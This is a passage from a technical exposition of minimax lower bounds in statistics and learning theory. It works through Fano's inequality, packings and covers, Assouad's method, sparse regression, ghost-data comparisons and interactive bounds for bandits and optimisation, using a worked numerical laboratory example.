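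| 10,000 | 0.0000625 | 0.22 | 10 |

In high dimensions the Fano bound is about 46 times too small, but this factor does not grow with d or n, so the minimax rate is d/n.

Using the centre as the reference improves the constant. Two candidates on opposite sides of the ball can be almost 8δ apart, so a proof that used the largest divergence between any two candidates would have to allow for four times as much information. Its bound would be a quarter as large, about 0.0005.

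A lower bound that uses many candidates does not necessarily depend on the dimension. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* also uses Pinsker's inequality to prove a bound for many hypotheses. This bound is convenient when the KL divergences from the reference to the candidates are easy to control but those from the candidates to the reference are not. For large M, it shows that the error is at least about 1 − √(K/2), where K is the average divergence from the reference to the candidates. It therefore guarantees an error of at least 1/2 only while K is at most about 1/2, however many candidates there are. For the laboratory's packing, this gives a risk of at least about 0.00003, regardless of d. With Fano's inequality, the divergence can grow in proportion to log M, which here is proportional to d.

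Proofs for different learning problems follow the same plan. *Provably Data-driven Lagrangian Relaxation for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026) uses it to prove a lower bound for any algorithm that learns parameters for a family of integer optimisation problems from examples. The proof constructs a finite set of problem distributions whose best parameters are far apart, although the KL divergences between the distributions are small.

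### When a near miss counts as success

So far, the candidates had to be well separated, and any wrong choice counted as a failure. This can make the bound much too weak. Suppose we skip the packing and take as candidates all 2^d vectors whose entries are +a or −a. Neighbouring candidates differ in a single sign and are only 2a apart, so the reduction can guarantee a squared error of only a² for each wrong answer. Whatever the value of a, the resulting bound is at most about 0.35σ²/n, which is 0.00035 for the laboratory and doesn't grow with d. A learner with too little information typically gets many signs wrong, but the proof counts only one.

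Duchi and Wainwright (2013), in *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation*, remove this waste by letting near misses count as successes. Fix a tolerance t, and call an answer a failure only if it is more than t away from the true candidate, for example if it has more than t wrong signs. Let N be the largest number of candidates within t of any one answer. If V is uniform and N is less than half of M, then

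P(failure) ≥ 1 − (I(V; X) + log 2) / log(M/N)

The proof uses the same indicator, but it now equals 1 only for a failure. After a success, V is one of at most N candidates, so up to log N of uncertainty remains, whereas in the earlier proof a success determined V exactly. This is why log M becomes log(M/N). The ratio M/N is roughly the number of regions that the learner must tell apart. When t = 0, N is 1 and the bound reduces to the usual form.

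For the laboratory, let t be 15 signs out of 100:

1. About 3 × 10¹⁷ of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ sign patterns are within 15 signs of any given one, so log(M/N) is about 29.1.
2. Two patterns that differ in at least 16 signs are at least 2a√16 = 8a apart. A failure therefore implies an estimation error of at least 4a, or a squared error of at least 16a².
3. With the zero vector as reference, the information is at most nda²/(2σ²) = 50,000a².
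4. The failure probability is at least 1/2 when a² is about 0.00028, which gives a minimax risk of at least 8a², or about 0.0022.

The same candidates that gave 0.00034 under exact identification now match the packing's 0.0021, and nobody had to build a packing.

The saving is greater in problems where a suitable packing is hard to construct. Duchi and Wainwright consider vectors with at most s non-zero entries out of d. They take every vector with exactly s entries equal to +a or −a and the rest zero, and count an answer as correct if it differs from the truth in at most about s/4 places. This gives a lower bound of order σ²s log(d/s)/n, which matches the known rate up to constants.

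They then turn to a learner that observes such a vector θ only through noisy linear measurements Xθ, where X is now a known matrix. An earlier proof by Candès and Davenport needed a packing with special covariance properties. Here all the vectors are candidates, so the entries of a random one are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the bound on the information depends on X only through the sum of its squared entries, S. The minimax risk is therefore at least a constant times σ²sd log(d/s)/S. For suitable matrices, such as those with independent Gaussian entries, known methods attain this rate.

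Duchi and Wainwright also prove a version with no finite set of candidates at all. Let V be uniform over a region, and let failure mean an error of at least t. The ratio M/N becomes the volume of the region divided by the largest volume of it that a ball of radius t can contain. In the laboratory example, let the region be a ball of radius 2t, so that the ratio is at least 2^d. The estimate itself now serves as the answer, so the proof no longer has to round it to the nearest candidate. The information is at most 2nt²/σ², and a failure probability of 1/2 gives

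minimax risk ≥ (d − 2)(log 2)σ²/(8n)

This is about 0.0085 for the laboratory, four times the packing bound and about a twelfth of the true value.

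## Choosing the set of hypotheses

Fano's inequality gives a lower bound for any finite set of candidates, but the bound is close to zero if the set is badly chosen. A good set has many candidates, because the bound depends on how the information in the data compares with log M, where M is the number of candidates. As in the two-point method, the candidates must also be close enough together to be hard to distinguish from the data, yet far enough apart that choosing the wrong one produces a large error. Scarlett and Cevher call the choice "somewhat of an art", since a set that looks obvious in a finished proof can be hard to find for a new problem.

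For Gaussian data, Rigollet and Hütter state the trade-off in one theorem. Suppose there are M ≥ 5 candidates whose pairwise squared distances are all at least 4φ and at most (2ασ²/n) log M, for some α below 1/4. Then for every estimator, there is at least one candidate for which the squared error is at least φ with probability at least 1/2 − 2α. Both distance conditions can hold only if φ is at most ασ² log M/(2n), so using more candidates allows a larger φ, provided they still fit within the distance limits. In d dimensions, a ball of radius R holds at most (1 + 2/c)^d points that are pairwise cR apart, so for fixed c, log M can grow at most linearly with d.

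The resulting bound applies to every class that contains the candidates. In the laboratory example, all 10³⁰ candidates in the packing lie within 0.26 of one centre, so the minimax risk would be at least 0.0021 even if the laboratory knew the vector of true means to within 0.26 before taking any measurements.

### Explicit, random and maximal sets

In some problems one can write the candidates down explicitly. Suppose the laboratory knows that at most one of its 100 means differs from zero. For this kind of problem, Scarlett and Cevher use the 2d vectors with one entry of ±ε and zeros elsewhere. Any two candidates have a squared distance of at least 2ε², and each has a KL divergence of nε²/2 from the zero vector when σ is 1. Fano's inequality guarantees an error probability of at least 1/2 when ε² = log(d/2)/n, which is 0.0039 here. The minimax risk is therefore at least ε²/4, or about 0.001.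 The bound grows with log d instead of d, which is the correct rate when only one mean can be non-zero.

When there is no natural list of hypotheses, choosing them at random often works. We can represent each hypothesis as a string of d signs and choose each sign by flipping a fair coin. Two random strings of length 100 differ in about 50 places. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a count of coin flips strays from its average, they differ in fewer than 25 places with probability at most e^(−12.5), about four in a million. A set of 518 strings has 133,903 pairs, so the chance that any pair is this close is at most one half. Therefore some set of 518 strings has no pair this close, though this proof does not construct one. This is a case of the Varshamov–Gilbert lemma, which guarantees about e^(d/16) strings of length d that differ pairwise in at least d/4 places.

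If we replace the signs with entries of +a and −a and use the zero vector as the reference, the 518 candidates give a lower bound of 0.0006 for the laboratory. The ball packing gave a larger bound, 0.0021, because it had 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, but both bounds grow in proportion to d/n because log M is proportional to d in both. Rigollet and Hütter chose their constants for convenience, and these give a bound of 0.000012 for the laboratory. That is below the two-point bound, which their bound exceeds only above 512 dimensions.

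The ball packing is maximal because no further point fits in the ball, which the proof chose to suit the problem. A maximal packing of the whole class avoids the need to find a suitable region.

### Yang and Barron's global method

A packing of a whole class contains hypotheses that are far apart, and the KL divergence between two of them can be very large. Earlier proofs bounded the information by the largest such divergence, so the hypotheses had to come from a small region of the class. Yang and Barron (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence*, removed this restriction by using a better reference distribution.

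The argument uses a cover, a finite set of N distributions such that every distribution in the class has a KL divergence of at most ε² to some member of the set.

1. Take as reference Q the equal mixture of the members' distributions for n samples.
2. The density of Q is at least 1/N times the density of any one member.
3. The divergence from a candidate to Q is therefore at most log N plus its divergence to the nearest member, which is at most nε².
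4. The information in the data is at most the largest of these divergences, so it is at most log N + nε².

Candidates that lie far apart now add only log N to the bound on the information. We choose ε so that log N equals nε², which limits the information to 2nε². We then choose a packing of the class with log M = 4nε² + 2 log 2. Any test among its members is wrong at least half the time, so the minimax risk is at least an eighth of the squared separation. The proof needs only the covering number and the packing number as functions of scale, which approximation theorists had already worked out for many classes of functions.

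Scarlett and Cevher apply the method to estimating a probability density on the interval from 0 to 1. The density is at least some η > 0 everywhere, and its total movement up and down is at most Γ. The loss is the integrated squared difference between the true and estimated densities. For this class, the logarithm of the size of the largest packing with separation ε is of order 1/ε. Roughly, this is because a function with limited total movement can have about 1/ε independent steps of height ε.

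Because the densities are at least η, the KL divergence between two of them is at most their squared distance divided by η. A cover in distance therefore also serves as a cover in KL. Ignoring constants, the information is at most 1/ε + nε², and the two terms are equal when ε is n^(−1/3). Both are then n^(1/3). A packing with log M of order n^(1/3) has a separation of order n^(−1/3), so

minimax risk ≥ constant × n^(−2/3)

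Yang and Barron prove a matching upper bound. With eight times as many samples, the squared error in estimating the density falls by a factor of four, compared with a factor of eight in the laboratory example.

The packing and the cover end up at the same scale because halving the separation doubles log M. Yang and Barron require a "rich" class, meaning that halving the separation multiplies log M by at least some fixed factor greater than 1. Finite-dimensional classes fail this condition because, in d dimensions, log M at separation ε is about d log(1/ε). Halving ε adds only d log 2, and doubling log M requires squaring ε.

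The laboratory example shows how much this weakens the bound. Suppose the vector of true means has length at most 10. A cover of radius 0.32 limits the information to 466 natural units, a reasonable estimate given that the data carry 345 under a comparable Gaussian prior. For an error probability of 1/2, log M must be about 934, and a packing that large is guaranteed to exist only when its separation is as small as 0.0009. The resulting bound on the risk is 0.0000001. An error probability of 9 percent allows a coarser packing and raises the bound to 0.00008, the largest value this argument can give. As n grows, the bound falls like 1/(n log n) instead of 1/n.

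Guntuboyina (2010), in *Lower bounds for the minimax risk using f-divergences, and applications*, traces the loss to the KL divergence and repairs it with the chi-square divergence. If C is the average chi-square divergence from the candidates to a common reference, every test has an error probability of at least

1 − 1/M − √(C/M)

If the reference distribution is the mixture over a cover of radius r, then C is at most N × exp(nr²/σ²) for Gaussian data. Fano's inequality requires log M to be at least twice the information, but here it is enough for M to be four times C. A packing finer than the cover by a constant factor has enough points, and the bound has the right rate. The table compares the three bounds for 100 means.

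| Samples n | Local packing, Fano | Whole class, KL | Whole class, chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0021 | 0.00008 | 0.00055 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000021 | 0.00000005 | 0.00000056 |

Another remedy is to apply Yang and Barron's bound to a well-chosen part of the class. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) does this for estimating a distribution over K outcomes. The bound gives the expected rate of K/n only when the problem is restricted to a subset on which the covering and packing numbers match.

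Local packings work in both settings. *High-dimensional Adaptive Minimax Sparse Estimation with Interactions* (2018) fixes a fraction a and defines the local entropy at scale ε as the logarithm of the largest number of points, at least aε apart, that fit in a ball of radius ε, maximized over the ball's center. In d dimensions this is of order d at every scale. Setting it equal to nε² gives ε² of order d/n, the correct rate.

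Yang and Barron prove that a suitable local packing always exists in rich classes. A fine packing of the class has many more points than a coarse cover has balls, so at least one ball must contain many of the points. *Resolvable Fourier Degree and Minimax Estimation on the Boolean Hypercube* (Biau, 2026) cites a series of papers since 2023 that characterise minimax rates by local packing numbers and construct estimators that achieve them.

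### Sparse regression and the cost of an unknown support

Duchi and Wainwright treated sparse linear regression by counting near misses as successes. The learner sees n noisy measurements Xθ, where X is a known matrix with one column per variable and at most k of the d entries of θ are non-zero. The positions of the non-zero entries form the support. With 100 variables and k = 5, there are 75,287,520 possible supports of size 5. In general there are at least (d/k)^k supports of size k, so identifying one takes at least k log(d/k) natural units of information.

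Scarlett and Cevher carry out the near-miss proof with explicit constants. As before, S is the sum of the squared entries of X.

1. The candidates are again the vectors with exactly k entries equal to +a or −a, so log M is at least k log(d/k).
2. An answer counts as correct if it differs from the truth in at most k/2 places. When k is small compared with d, at most about exp((k/2) log(d/k)) candidates are that close to any one answer, so log(M/N) is at least about (k/2) log(d/k).
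3. Two candidates that differ in more places are at least a√(k/2) apart, so a failure implies a squared error of at least ka²/8.
4. With pure noise as the reference, the information is at most a²kS/(2σ²d).
5. Choosing a² = σ²d log(d/k)/(2S) makes the information half of log(M/N), so the learner fails about half the time.

Multiplying the cost of a failure by its probability gives

minimax risk ≥ σ²kd log(d/k)/(32S)

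up to terms that vanish as k/d goes to zero. If the entries of X have typical size 1, S is about nd and the bound becomes σ²k log(d/k)/(32n). Reaching a squared error of ε then takes at least σ²k log(d/k)/(32ε) measurements.

The laboratory example is a special case in which each measurement picks out one mean, so S is exactly nd. If five means can be non-zero, the Fano bound is about 0.0005, which is weaker than a bound that is easier to prove. A learner who knew which five means to estimate would have a minimax risk of kσ²/n = 0.005, and a learner without that knowledge cannot do better. But the Fano bound grows with log d, while the easier bound does not depend on d.

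The logarithm arises because the support is unknown. *Interplay of minimax estimation and minimax support recovery under sparsity* (2018) makes this explicit by splitting the error into the part that remains when the support is known and the part that comes from finding the support when the values of the non-zero entries are known. The paper derives a separate lower bound for each part from tests between two hypotheses, with the aim of getting sharper results than Fano's inequality gives.

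The same error term appears outside linear models. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2010), in *Minimax-optimal rates for sparse additive models over kernel classes via convex programming*, replace each coefficient with an unknown smooth function of one variable. When s of d variables matter, the error is of order s log(d)/n plus s times the error of estimating one such function. Biau finds a term of log C(d, s)/n when the unknown function is increasing and depends on s of d yes-or-no variables, where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose the s variables.

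The bound depends on X only through S, so no arrangement of measurements with the same S can beat it. Candès and Davenport (2011), in *How well can we estimate a sparse vector?*, first proved it for every matrix and every estimator. They used a concentration inequality for random matrices to show that a suitable packing exists.

The error can be much larger if X is badly designed. If two columns are identical, the data cannot reveal which of the two variables has the non-zero coefficient, and the worst-case error is unlimited even without noise. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2009) account for this in *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over ℓq-balls* by adding a term to their lower bound that measures how far apart two sparse vectors can be while producing the same measurements. The rest of their bound assumes that X does not stretch any vector with at most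 2k non-zero entries too much.

Their matching upper bound also requires that X does not shrink any such vector too much, which rules out duplicate columns. Under both conditions, the minimax risk is of order σ²k log(d/k)/n. Predicting the noiseless measurements Xθ is easier, because it requires only the combined effect of duplicate columns, not their separate coefficients. For that loss, the same rate is an upper bound for every X. Least squares over all possible supports attains these rates but has to search through every support. Raskutti and colleagues note that faster methods such as the Lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, reach the same rate under somewhat stronger conditions on X.

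### Assouad's method

In Fano's method, the learner must identify a whole vector of signs, whereas Assouad's method tests each sign separately and adds up the errors. In the laboratory example, let each of the 100 true means be +a or −a, with the signs chosen by independent fair coin flips. The 2¹⁰⁰ candidates are then the corners of a 100-dimensional cube.

1. Read off a guess for each sign from the estimate. If the guess for one mean is wrong, the estimate of that mean is on the wrong side of zero, and its squared error is at least a².
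2. The total squared error is the sum over the 100 means, so its expected value is at least a² times the expected number of wrong signs.
3. To bound the error for one sign, reveal the other 99 to the learner. Extra knowledge cannot hurt, and what remains is a test between two points whose KL divergence is 2na²/σ².
4. Choose a = σ/(2√n), which puts the two points as far apart as in the earlier two-point example. The divergence is again 1/2, and the average error for each sign is at least 1/4.

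Adding up the contributions of the d signs gives

minimax risk ≥ d × a²/4 = dσ²/(16n)

For the laboratory, Assouad's bound is 0.00625, exactly 100 times the two-point bound and about three times the 0.0021 from Fano's method with a packing. The continuum version of Fano's inequality gives a slightly better bound, 0.0085. Using the exact total variation distance and the best choice of a, as in the refined two-point bound, raises Assouad's bound to 0.017, about a sixth of the true minimax risk.

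Kim (2018), in *minimax II*, states the general lemma. Label the candidates by strings of m bits. Suppose that, for any answer and any two candidates, the answer's losses under the two candidates add up to at least δ times the number of bits in which their labels differ. Suppose also that the data distributions of any two candidates whose labels differ in exactly one bit overlap by at least c, where the overlap is 1 minus the total variation distance. Then the minimax risk is at least cδm/4. In the laboratory example, δ is 2a², c is 1/2 and m is 100, which again gives 0.00625.

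The lemma requires only neighbouring candidates to be hard to tell apart. Opposite corners of the laboratory's cube have a KL divergence of 50, so a test between those two alone would almost never be wrong. The proof also does not require a packing or a bound on the mutual information.

Assouad's method also gives the n^(−2/3) rate for densities without covering numbers. The construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into m equal pieces. On each piece, it raises a flat density by h on one half and lowers it by h on the other, and one bit decides which half goes up. The limit on total movement forces h to be of order 1/m. Two densities that differ in one bit have a KL divergence of order nh²/m for n samples, which stays bounded if m is of order n^(1/3). The squared errors on the pieces add up to order h², or n^(−2/3). Proofs for smooth functions often use a similar cube of small bumps.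 Yang and Barron cite Birgé's remark that Fano's method with local packings resembles Assouad's lemma.

Assouad's method works when the loss adds up over the coordinates and each coordinate can vary on its own. Sparse vectors break the second condition, because a learner who knows that only five of 100 means are non-zero can rule out almost all corners of the cube. A cube on five fixed positions is still allowed, but it gives a bound of only kσ²/(16n), or 0.0003, which lacks the logarithm because the positions are known. Finding which means are non-zero is a choice among many alternatives, which Fano's inequality handles directly.

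Fano's method is also the better choice when the loss is not a sum over coordinates. Suppose the laboratory cares only about its worst estimate, so that the loss is the largest of the 100 squared errors. Getting all 100 signs wrong then gives no greater loss than getting one wrong, so Assouad's bound does not grow with the number of coordinates. Fano's method still works with the 200 candidates that have a single non-zero entry, because any two of them differ by at least ε in some coordinate. The same calculation as before gives a lower bound of σ² log(d/2)/(8n), or about 0.0005. The sample mean attains this rate, because the largest of d squared Gaussian errors grows like log d.

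## A general form that covers Le Cam, Fano and learners that choose their data

Le Cam's method relies on total variation, Fano's on mutual information, and Assouad's on a sum of two-way tests. All three follow from comparing the real experiment with an imaginary one in which the data are independent of the truth. A learner can succeed only by luck in the imaginary experiment, and the data-processing inequality limits how much better it can do in the real one.

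### Real data and ghost data

Suppose we draw the truth V from a prior, generate the dataset X from the corresponding distribution P_V, and run the learner on X. The learner succeeds if its loss is below some chosen level Δ, and s is the probability of success. Now suppose we draw V as before, but take the dataset from a fixed distribution Q that doesn't depend on V, and run the same learner on it. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, call such a dataset "ghost data". Let g be the probability of success in this second experiment.

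Success is a yes-or-no answer computed from the truth and the dataset together. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the two distributions of that answer is at most the divergence between the two distributions of the pair (V, X). Since V has the same distribution in both experiments, only the dataset contributes:

kl(s, g) ≤ average over v of KL(P_v, Q)

Here kl(s, g) = s log(s/g) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − g)) is the KL divergence between flips of two coins with biases s and g. If Q is the average of the P_v, the right-hand side is the mutual information I(V; X).

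Fano's inequality now takes two lines. Let V be uniform over M candidates, and let success mean naming V exactly. Ghost data carry no information about V, so every learner succeeds on them with probability 1/M. Substituting g = 1/M and writing p = 1 − s for the error probability gives

log M − h(p) − p log(M − 1) ≤ I(V; X)

which is the exact form of the inequality. With 1,024 candidates, luck alone succeeds only about 0.1 percent of the time.

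The earlier proof used the chain rule, which is special to entropy. This proof uses only data processing, and Scarlett and Cevher note that most generalisations of Fano's inequality start from it for that reason.

### Other divergences

An f-divergence is the average of f(p/q) under Q, where p and q are the densities and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. KL, total variation, the squared Hellinger distance and the chi-square divergence are all f-divergences. Data processing holds for every f-divergence, so the comparison between s and g works with any of them in place of KL.

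With total variation, the general bound becomes s − g ≤ average TV(P_v, Q). For two equally likely hypotheses, g is 1/2, and if Q is the average of the two distributions, its distance from each is TV/2, where TV is the distance between them. So s is at most ½(1 + TV), which is Le Cam's bound. The chi-square divergence gives s ≤ g + √(gC), where C is the average divergence from the candidates to Q. With g = 1/M, this is Guntuboyina's bound from the last section.

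The choice of divergence matters most when there are many hypotheses. Suppose M equally likely Gaussian candidates all lie at distance r from a common centre, and let Q be the distribution of the data at that centre. The table shows the largest value of nr²/σ² at which each divergence still guarantees an error probability of at least one half.

| Divergence | M = 1,024 | M = 2¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1.8 | 1.8 |
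| Squared Hellinger | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| KL | 5.5 | 67.9 |
| Chi-square | 5.5 | 67.9 |

Total variation and the squared Hellinger distance never exceed 1, so they can grow only a little with the number of candidates, M. KL and chi-square have no upper limit, and the distance they allow grows with log M. Total variation and squared Hellinger remain useful when KL is infinite.

### Any prior, including continuous ones

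Nothing so far requires a uniform prior. Let g* be the largest prior probability that a single fixed answer is a success. On ghost data the learner's answer is independent of V, so g is at most g*, whatever the learner does. Chen and colleagues obtain

Bayes risk ≥ Δ × [1 − (I + log 2) / log(1/g*)]

where I is the mutual information between the truth and the data.

This can improve greatly on the entropy form when the prior is very uneven. Suppose there are no data and a million candidates, of which a thousand equally likely ones share almost all the probability. The entropy form compares the uncertainty, log 1,000, with log 1,000,000, and gives a lower bound of only 45 percent on the error probability. The new form gives 90 percent because g* is about 1/1,000. Without the simplification that introduces log 2, the bound is 99.9 percent, which is the correct value.

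The prior can also be continuous. In the laboratory example, suppose each of the 100 means has an independent Gaussian prior with variance 0.001. The thousand samples carry 34.7 natural units of information about the means. The best fixed answer is the prior mean, and the probability that the true vector lies within a squared distance of 0.0098 of it is below e^(−70.7). Setting Δ = 0.0098 therefore makes the bracket at least 1/2, so the Bayes risk is at least 0.0049. The exact Bayes risk under this prior is 0.05, about ten times the bound, but proving the bound requires neither a packing nor the formula for the best estimator.

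If the prior is uniform over a region and success means an error below t, g* is the largest share of the region's volume that a ball of radius t can contain. The result is the volume-ratio inequality of Duchi and Wainwright, which gave 0.0085 for the laboratory. They assume that the region and its intersections with balls have boundaries of finite area. The comparison with ghost data does not need this assumption.

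Feng, Yang and colleagues (2025) raise a small question about Duchi and Wainwright's inequality for finite sets, which counts near misses as successes. In *Learning CNF formulas from uniform random solutions in the local lemma regime*, they use it to prove a lower bound on learning a logical formula from random assignments that satisfy it, but they divide by log((M − N′)/N), which is smaller than Duchi and Wainwright's log(M/N). Here N and N′ are the largest and smallest numbers of candidates within the tolerance of a given one. Feng and colleagues remark that the original corollary "claimed a slightly stronger lower bound" and that the weaker one is enough for them.

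The remark identifies no mistake, and the stronger bound is correct. The underlying inequality gives

P(failure) ≥ (log(M/N) − I − log 2) / log((M − N′)/N)

If the numerator is positive, enlarging the denominator to log(M/N) can only lower the right-hand side, which gives the original corollary. If the numerator is negative, the corollary holds trivially because a probability can't be negative. Scarlett and Cevher prove the same stronger form. For sets as large as the laboratory's 2¹⁰⁰ sign patterns, the two versions are practically identical.

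The Bayes risk under a realistic prior can be far below the minimax risk. In *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning*, Goyal and Póczos (2026) study priors that concentrate on well-separated clusters of distributions, and they measure this concentration by a number k. The Bayes risk over such priors is of order √(k/n), up to a logarithmic factor, while the minimax risk over smooth distributions in d dimensions falls much more slowly with n when d is large. Their analysis assumes that the learner knows the prior.

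### Learners that choose their data

Up to this point the learner has received its data passively. Many learners choose them. An active learner picks which examples to have labelled, and an optimisation algorithm picks the points at which to evaluate a function. Let Xᵢ be the learner's i-th question, chosen in the light of all earlier answers, and Yᵢ the answer. The answers are no longer independent given the truth, because earlier answers influence later questions. The information still adds up, as long as each answer depends on the past only through the current question:

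I(V; all questions and answers) ≤ I(V; Y₁ | X₁) + … + I(V; Yₙ | Xₙ)

Scarlett and Cevher prove it in four steps.

1. By the chain rule, the total is the sum of what each question and answer add to the record so far.
2. The learner computes its question from that record, so the question adds nothing and only the answer counts.
3. Knowing the whole record leaves at most as much uncertainty about the answer as knowing only the current question.
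4. Once the truth and the question are known, the rest of the record has no bearing on the answer.

In the group-testing example, the laboratory fixed its pools in advance. If it instead chooses each pool after seeing the earlier results, each result still carries at most one bit, so it still needs at least 73 tests, or 138 if the results are noisy. Similarly, Scarlett and Cevher's lower bound for learning which variables in a forest-shaped network interact directly has the same threshold with and without adaptive sampling. For some other kinds of network, adaptive sampling provably helps.

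### Two functions that are hard to optimise

The same inequality yields a limit on optimisation, by an argument that Scarlett and Cevher adapt from Raginsky and Rakhlin (2011). An algorithm must minimise an unknown, strongly convex function on the interval from 0 to 1. Strongly convex here means that the function curves upwards at least as sharply as x²/2. At each query point, the algorithm receives the value and the slope, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². After n queries it returns a point, and its loss is the function's value there minus the function's minimum.

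1. Take two candidates, f₁(x) = ½(x − ½ + √(2ε))² and f₂(x) = ½(x − ½ − √(2ε))², with ε below 1/8 so that both minima lie inside the interval. Each has a minimum value of zero.
2. Their sum is (x − ½)² + 2ε, which is never below 2ε. No point can therefore have a loss below ε for both functions, and a point that is good for one reveals which function it is.
3. As the reference, use f₀(x) = ½(x − ½)². At every query point, the squared differences between f₀ and either candidate are at most 2ε in value and exactly 2ε in slope. One query has a KL divergence of at most (2ε + 2ε)/(2σ²) = 2ε/σ².
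4. By the adaptive bound, n queries carry at most 2nε/σ² units of information, however the algorithm chooses them.
5. If n is at most σ² log 2/(4ε), this is at most half a bit. The exact form of Fano's inequality for two hypotheses then gives an error probability of at least 0.11, so the expected loss exceeds ε/10.

Setting ε = 10δ shows that an expected loss of δ, for small δ, requires

n ≥ σ² log 2 / (40δ)

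queries. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.0001, that is at least 174 queries. Stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step against the noisy slope, needs a number of order σ²/δ, so the bound has the right rate. Choosing query points cleverly gains little here because the slopes of the two functions differ by the same amount everywhere.

### When most questions reveal nothing

The adaptive bound is much weaker when the value of a question depends on the unknown truth. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions, called arms, and observes a noisy reward for that arm only. Suppose there are 100 arms, each with noise variance 1. One has mean reward 0.1, the others have mean 0, and the learner must find the good one.

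The KL divergence of a single pull from a reference in which every arm has mean 0 is at most 0.1²/2 = 0.005. Fano's inequality with M = 100 then shows that a 50 percent success rate requires at least 322 pulls. That is about three per arm, far too few to detect a difference of 0.1 under noise of variance 1. The bound is weak because it counts every pull as providing the information that only a pull of the good arm can provide.

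Scarlett and Cevher warn against averaging over the arms instead, because the good arm is uniformly distributed at the start but need not be uniform given which arm the learner chooses to pull. A learner that has seen high rewards from an arm returns to it, so the arms it pulls late in the experiment are more likely than average to be the good one. Averaging would treat the good arm as equally likely to be any of the 100 at every pull. A pull would then carry only about 0.00005 units, and the minimum would rise to about 32,500 pulls.

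A valid argument lets the hard case depend on the learner. Suppose a learner makes T pulls in the reference model, where all 100 arms have mean 0. Fewer than 50 arms can receive more than T/50 pulls on average, and fewer than 50 can be the final answer more than 2 percent of the time. At least one arm therefore exceeds neither limit, and the hard case for this learner is the one in which that arm is the good one.

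The KL divergence between the two experiments is at most (T/50) × 0.005 = 0.0001T, because they differ only when the learner pulls that arm. By Pinsker's inequality, their total variation distance is at most √(0.00005T). On the ghost data from the reference model, the learner succeeds at most 2 percent of the time. For it to succeed half the time in the real experiment, the distance must be at least 0.48, which requires at least 4,600 pulls. For K arms and a gap of Δ, the same argument gives a lower bound of order K/Δ² pulls, which is the correct order, whereas the first argument gives only (log K)/Δ².

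### The interactive Fano method

Chen and colleagues turn this kind of argument into a general theorem. Let P_v now be the distribution of the learner's whole transcript (its questions, the answers and its final decision) when v is the truth. Choose any prior over v, any f-divergence and any reference distribution Q over transcripts. Let g be the probability that the loss is below Δ when v is drawn from the prior and the transcript is drawn independently from Q. If the average divergence from the P_v to Q is smaller than the divergence between coins with biases 1 − δ and g, then the loss is at least Δ with probability at least δ.

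The proof is the comparison from the start of this section. The theorem relaxes the separation condition. The classical Fano method requires hypotheses so far apart that no decision is good for two of them. The interactive version lets hypotheses share good decisions, provided the learner under study rarely picks a good decision on ghost data. In the bandit example, the prior put all its weight on a single model chosen based on the learner. The classical method would prove nothing with a single model, because it bounds g by the success of the best fixed answer.

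With total variation, the theorem gives the two-point method and its extension to mixtures. Applying that extension to each coordinate of a cube gives Assouad's bound. With KL divergence and a uniform prior, the theorem gives Fano's bound.

*Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2026) replaces all-or-nothing success with a score between 0 and 1 that depends on the loss. If we draw a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and record "yes" when it is at most the score, the probability of a "yes" equals the average score, so data processing applies as before. It now bounds the average score from above and below. For example, if the transcript carries 0.02 units of information about the truth, the average score on real data is within 0.1 of the average on ghost data. A suitable score also gives lower bounds on the average loss in the worst cases.

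### Exploration and estimation

The theorem also covers the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 as a general measure of difficulty for bandits and reinforcement learning. In the game that defines it, the learner picks one distribution of decisions for exploring and another for its final answer. An opponent then picks a model on which the final answer does badly. To keep this model hard to tell apart from a reference model by exploring, its squared Hellinger distance from the reference, averaged over the exploring distribution, must be at most ε². The coefficient is the learner's loss when both sides play optimally, for the reference model that makes this loss largest.

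After T rounds, the minimax risk is at least of the order of the coefficient at ε = 1/√T. For 100 arms, the best way to explore is to pull them all equally often. Raising one arm's mean by Δ then changes the average squared Hellinger distance by about Δ²/800. This change can be at most ε², so the opponent can choose a Δ of up to about 28ε. With K arms, the largest Δ is of order √K ε, and substituting ε = 1/√T gives T of order K/Δ² pulls, as before.

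The decision-estimation coefficient gives too small a lower bound in higher-dimensional problems. In a linear bandit, the decision is a vector of length at most 1 in d dimensions, and the mean reward is its inner product with an unknown vector. Learning to within ε of the best reward takes of order d²/ε² rounds, but the coefficient gives only d/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 rounds instead of 1,000,000. Chen and colleagues attribute the missing factor of d to the difficulty of estimation. The coefficient measures the difficulty of exploring and generalises the two-point method, whose bound was also too small by a factor of d in the laboratory example.

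Fano's method can supply the missing factor, but only if the proof tracks how the learner's information grows from round to round. Suppose the unknown vector has length r. A learner that knows the vector's direction gains up to r²/2 units of information per round, whereas one that knows nothing about it gains only about r²/(2d). Using the larger amount for every round gives d/r² rounds again. Rajaraman and colleagues (2023) instead bounded how fast the total can grow from one round to the next for any learner. Chen and colleagues use that bound in their theorem to obtain the correct d²/ε².

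That calculation is specific to linear rewards. For general problems, Chen and colleagues measure the difficulty of estimation with a fractional covering number. Suppose decisions are drawn at random from a distribution fixed in advance. The fractional covering number is the average number of draws needed to hit a decision within Δ of the best under the least favourable model, with the distribution chosen to make this number as small as possible. For K arms it is at most K, and when the loss is a distance between parameters it nearly coincides with the ordinary covering number.

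If N is this number, a learner needs at least on the order of log N rounds, provided no single round can have a large KL divergence from some reference model. About N/Δ² rounds are always enough when the goal is to maximise reward. Neither bound can be improved in terms of N alone, because bandits with K unrelated arms need roughly N/Δ² rounds, while d-dimensional linear bandits have a log N of order d.

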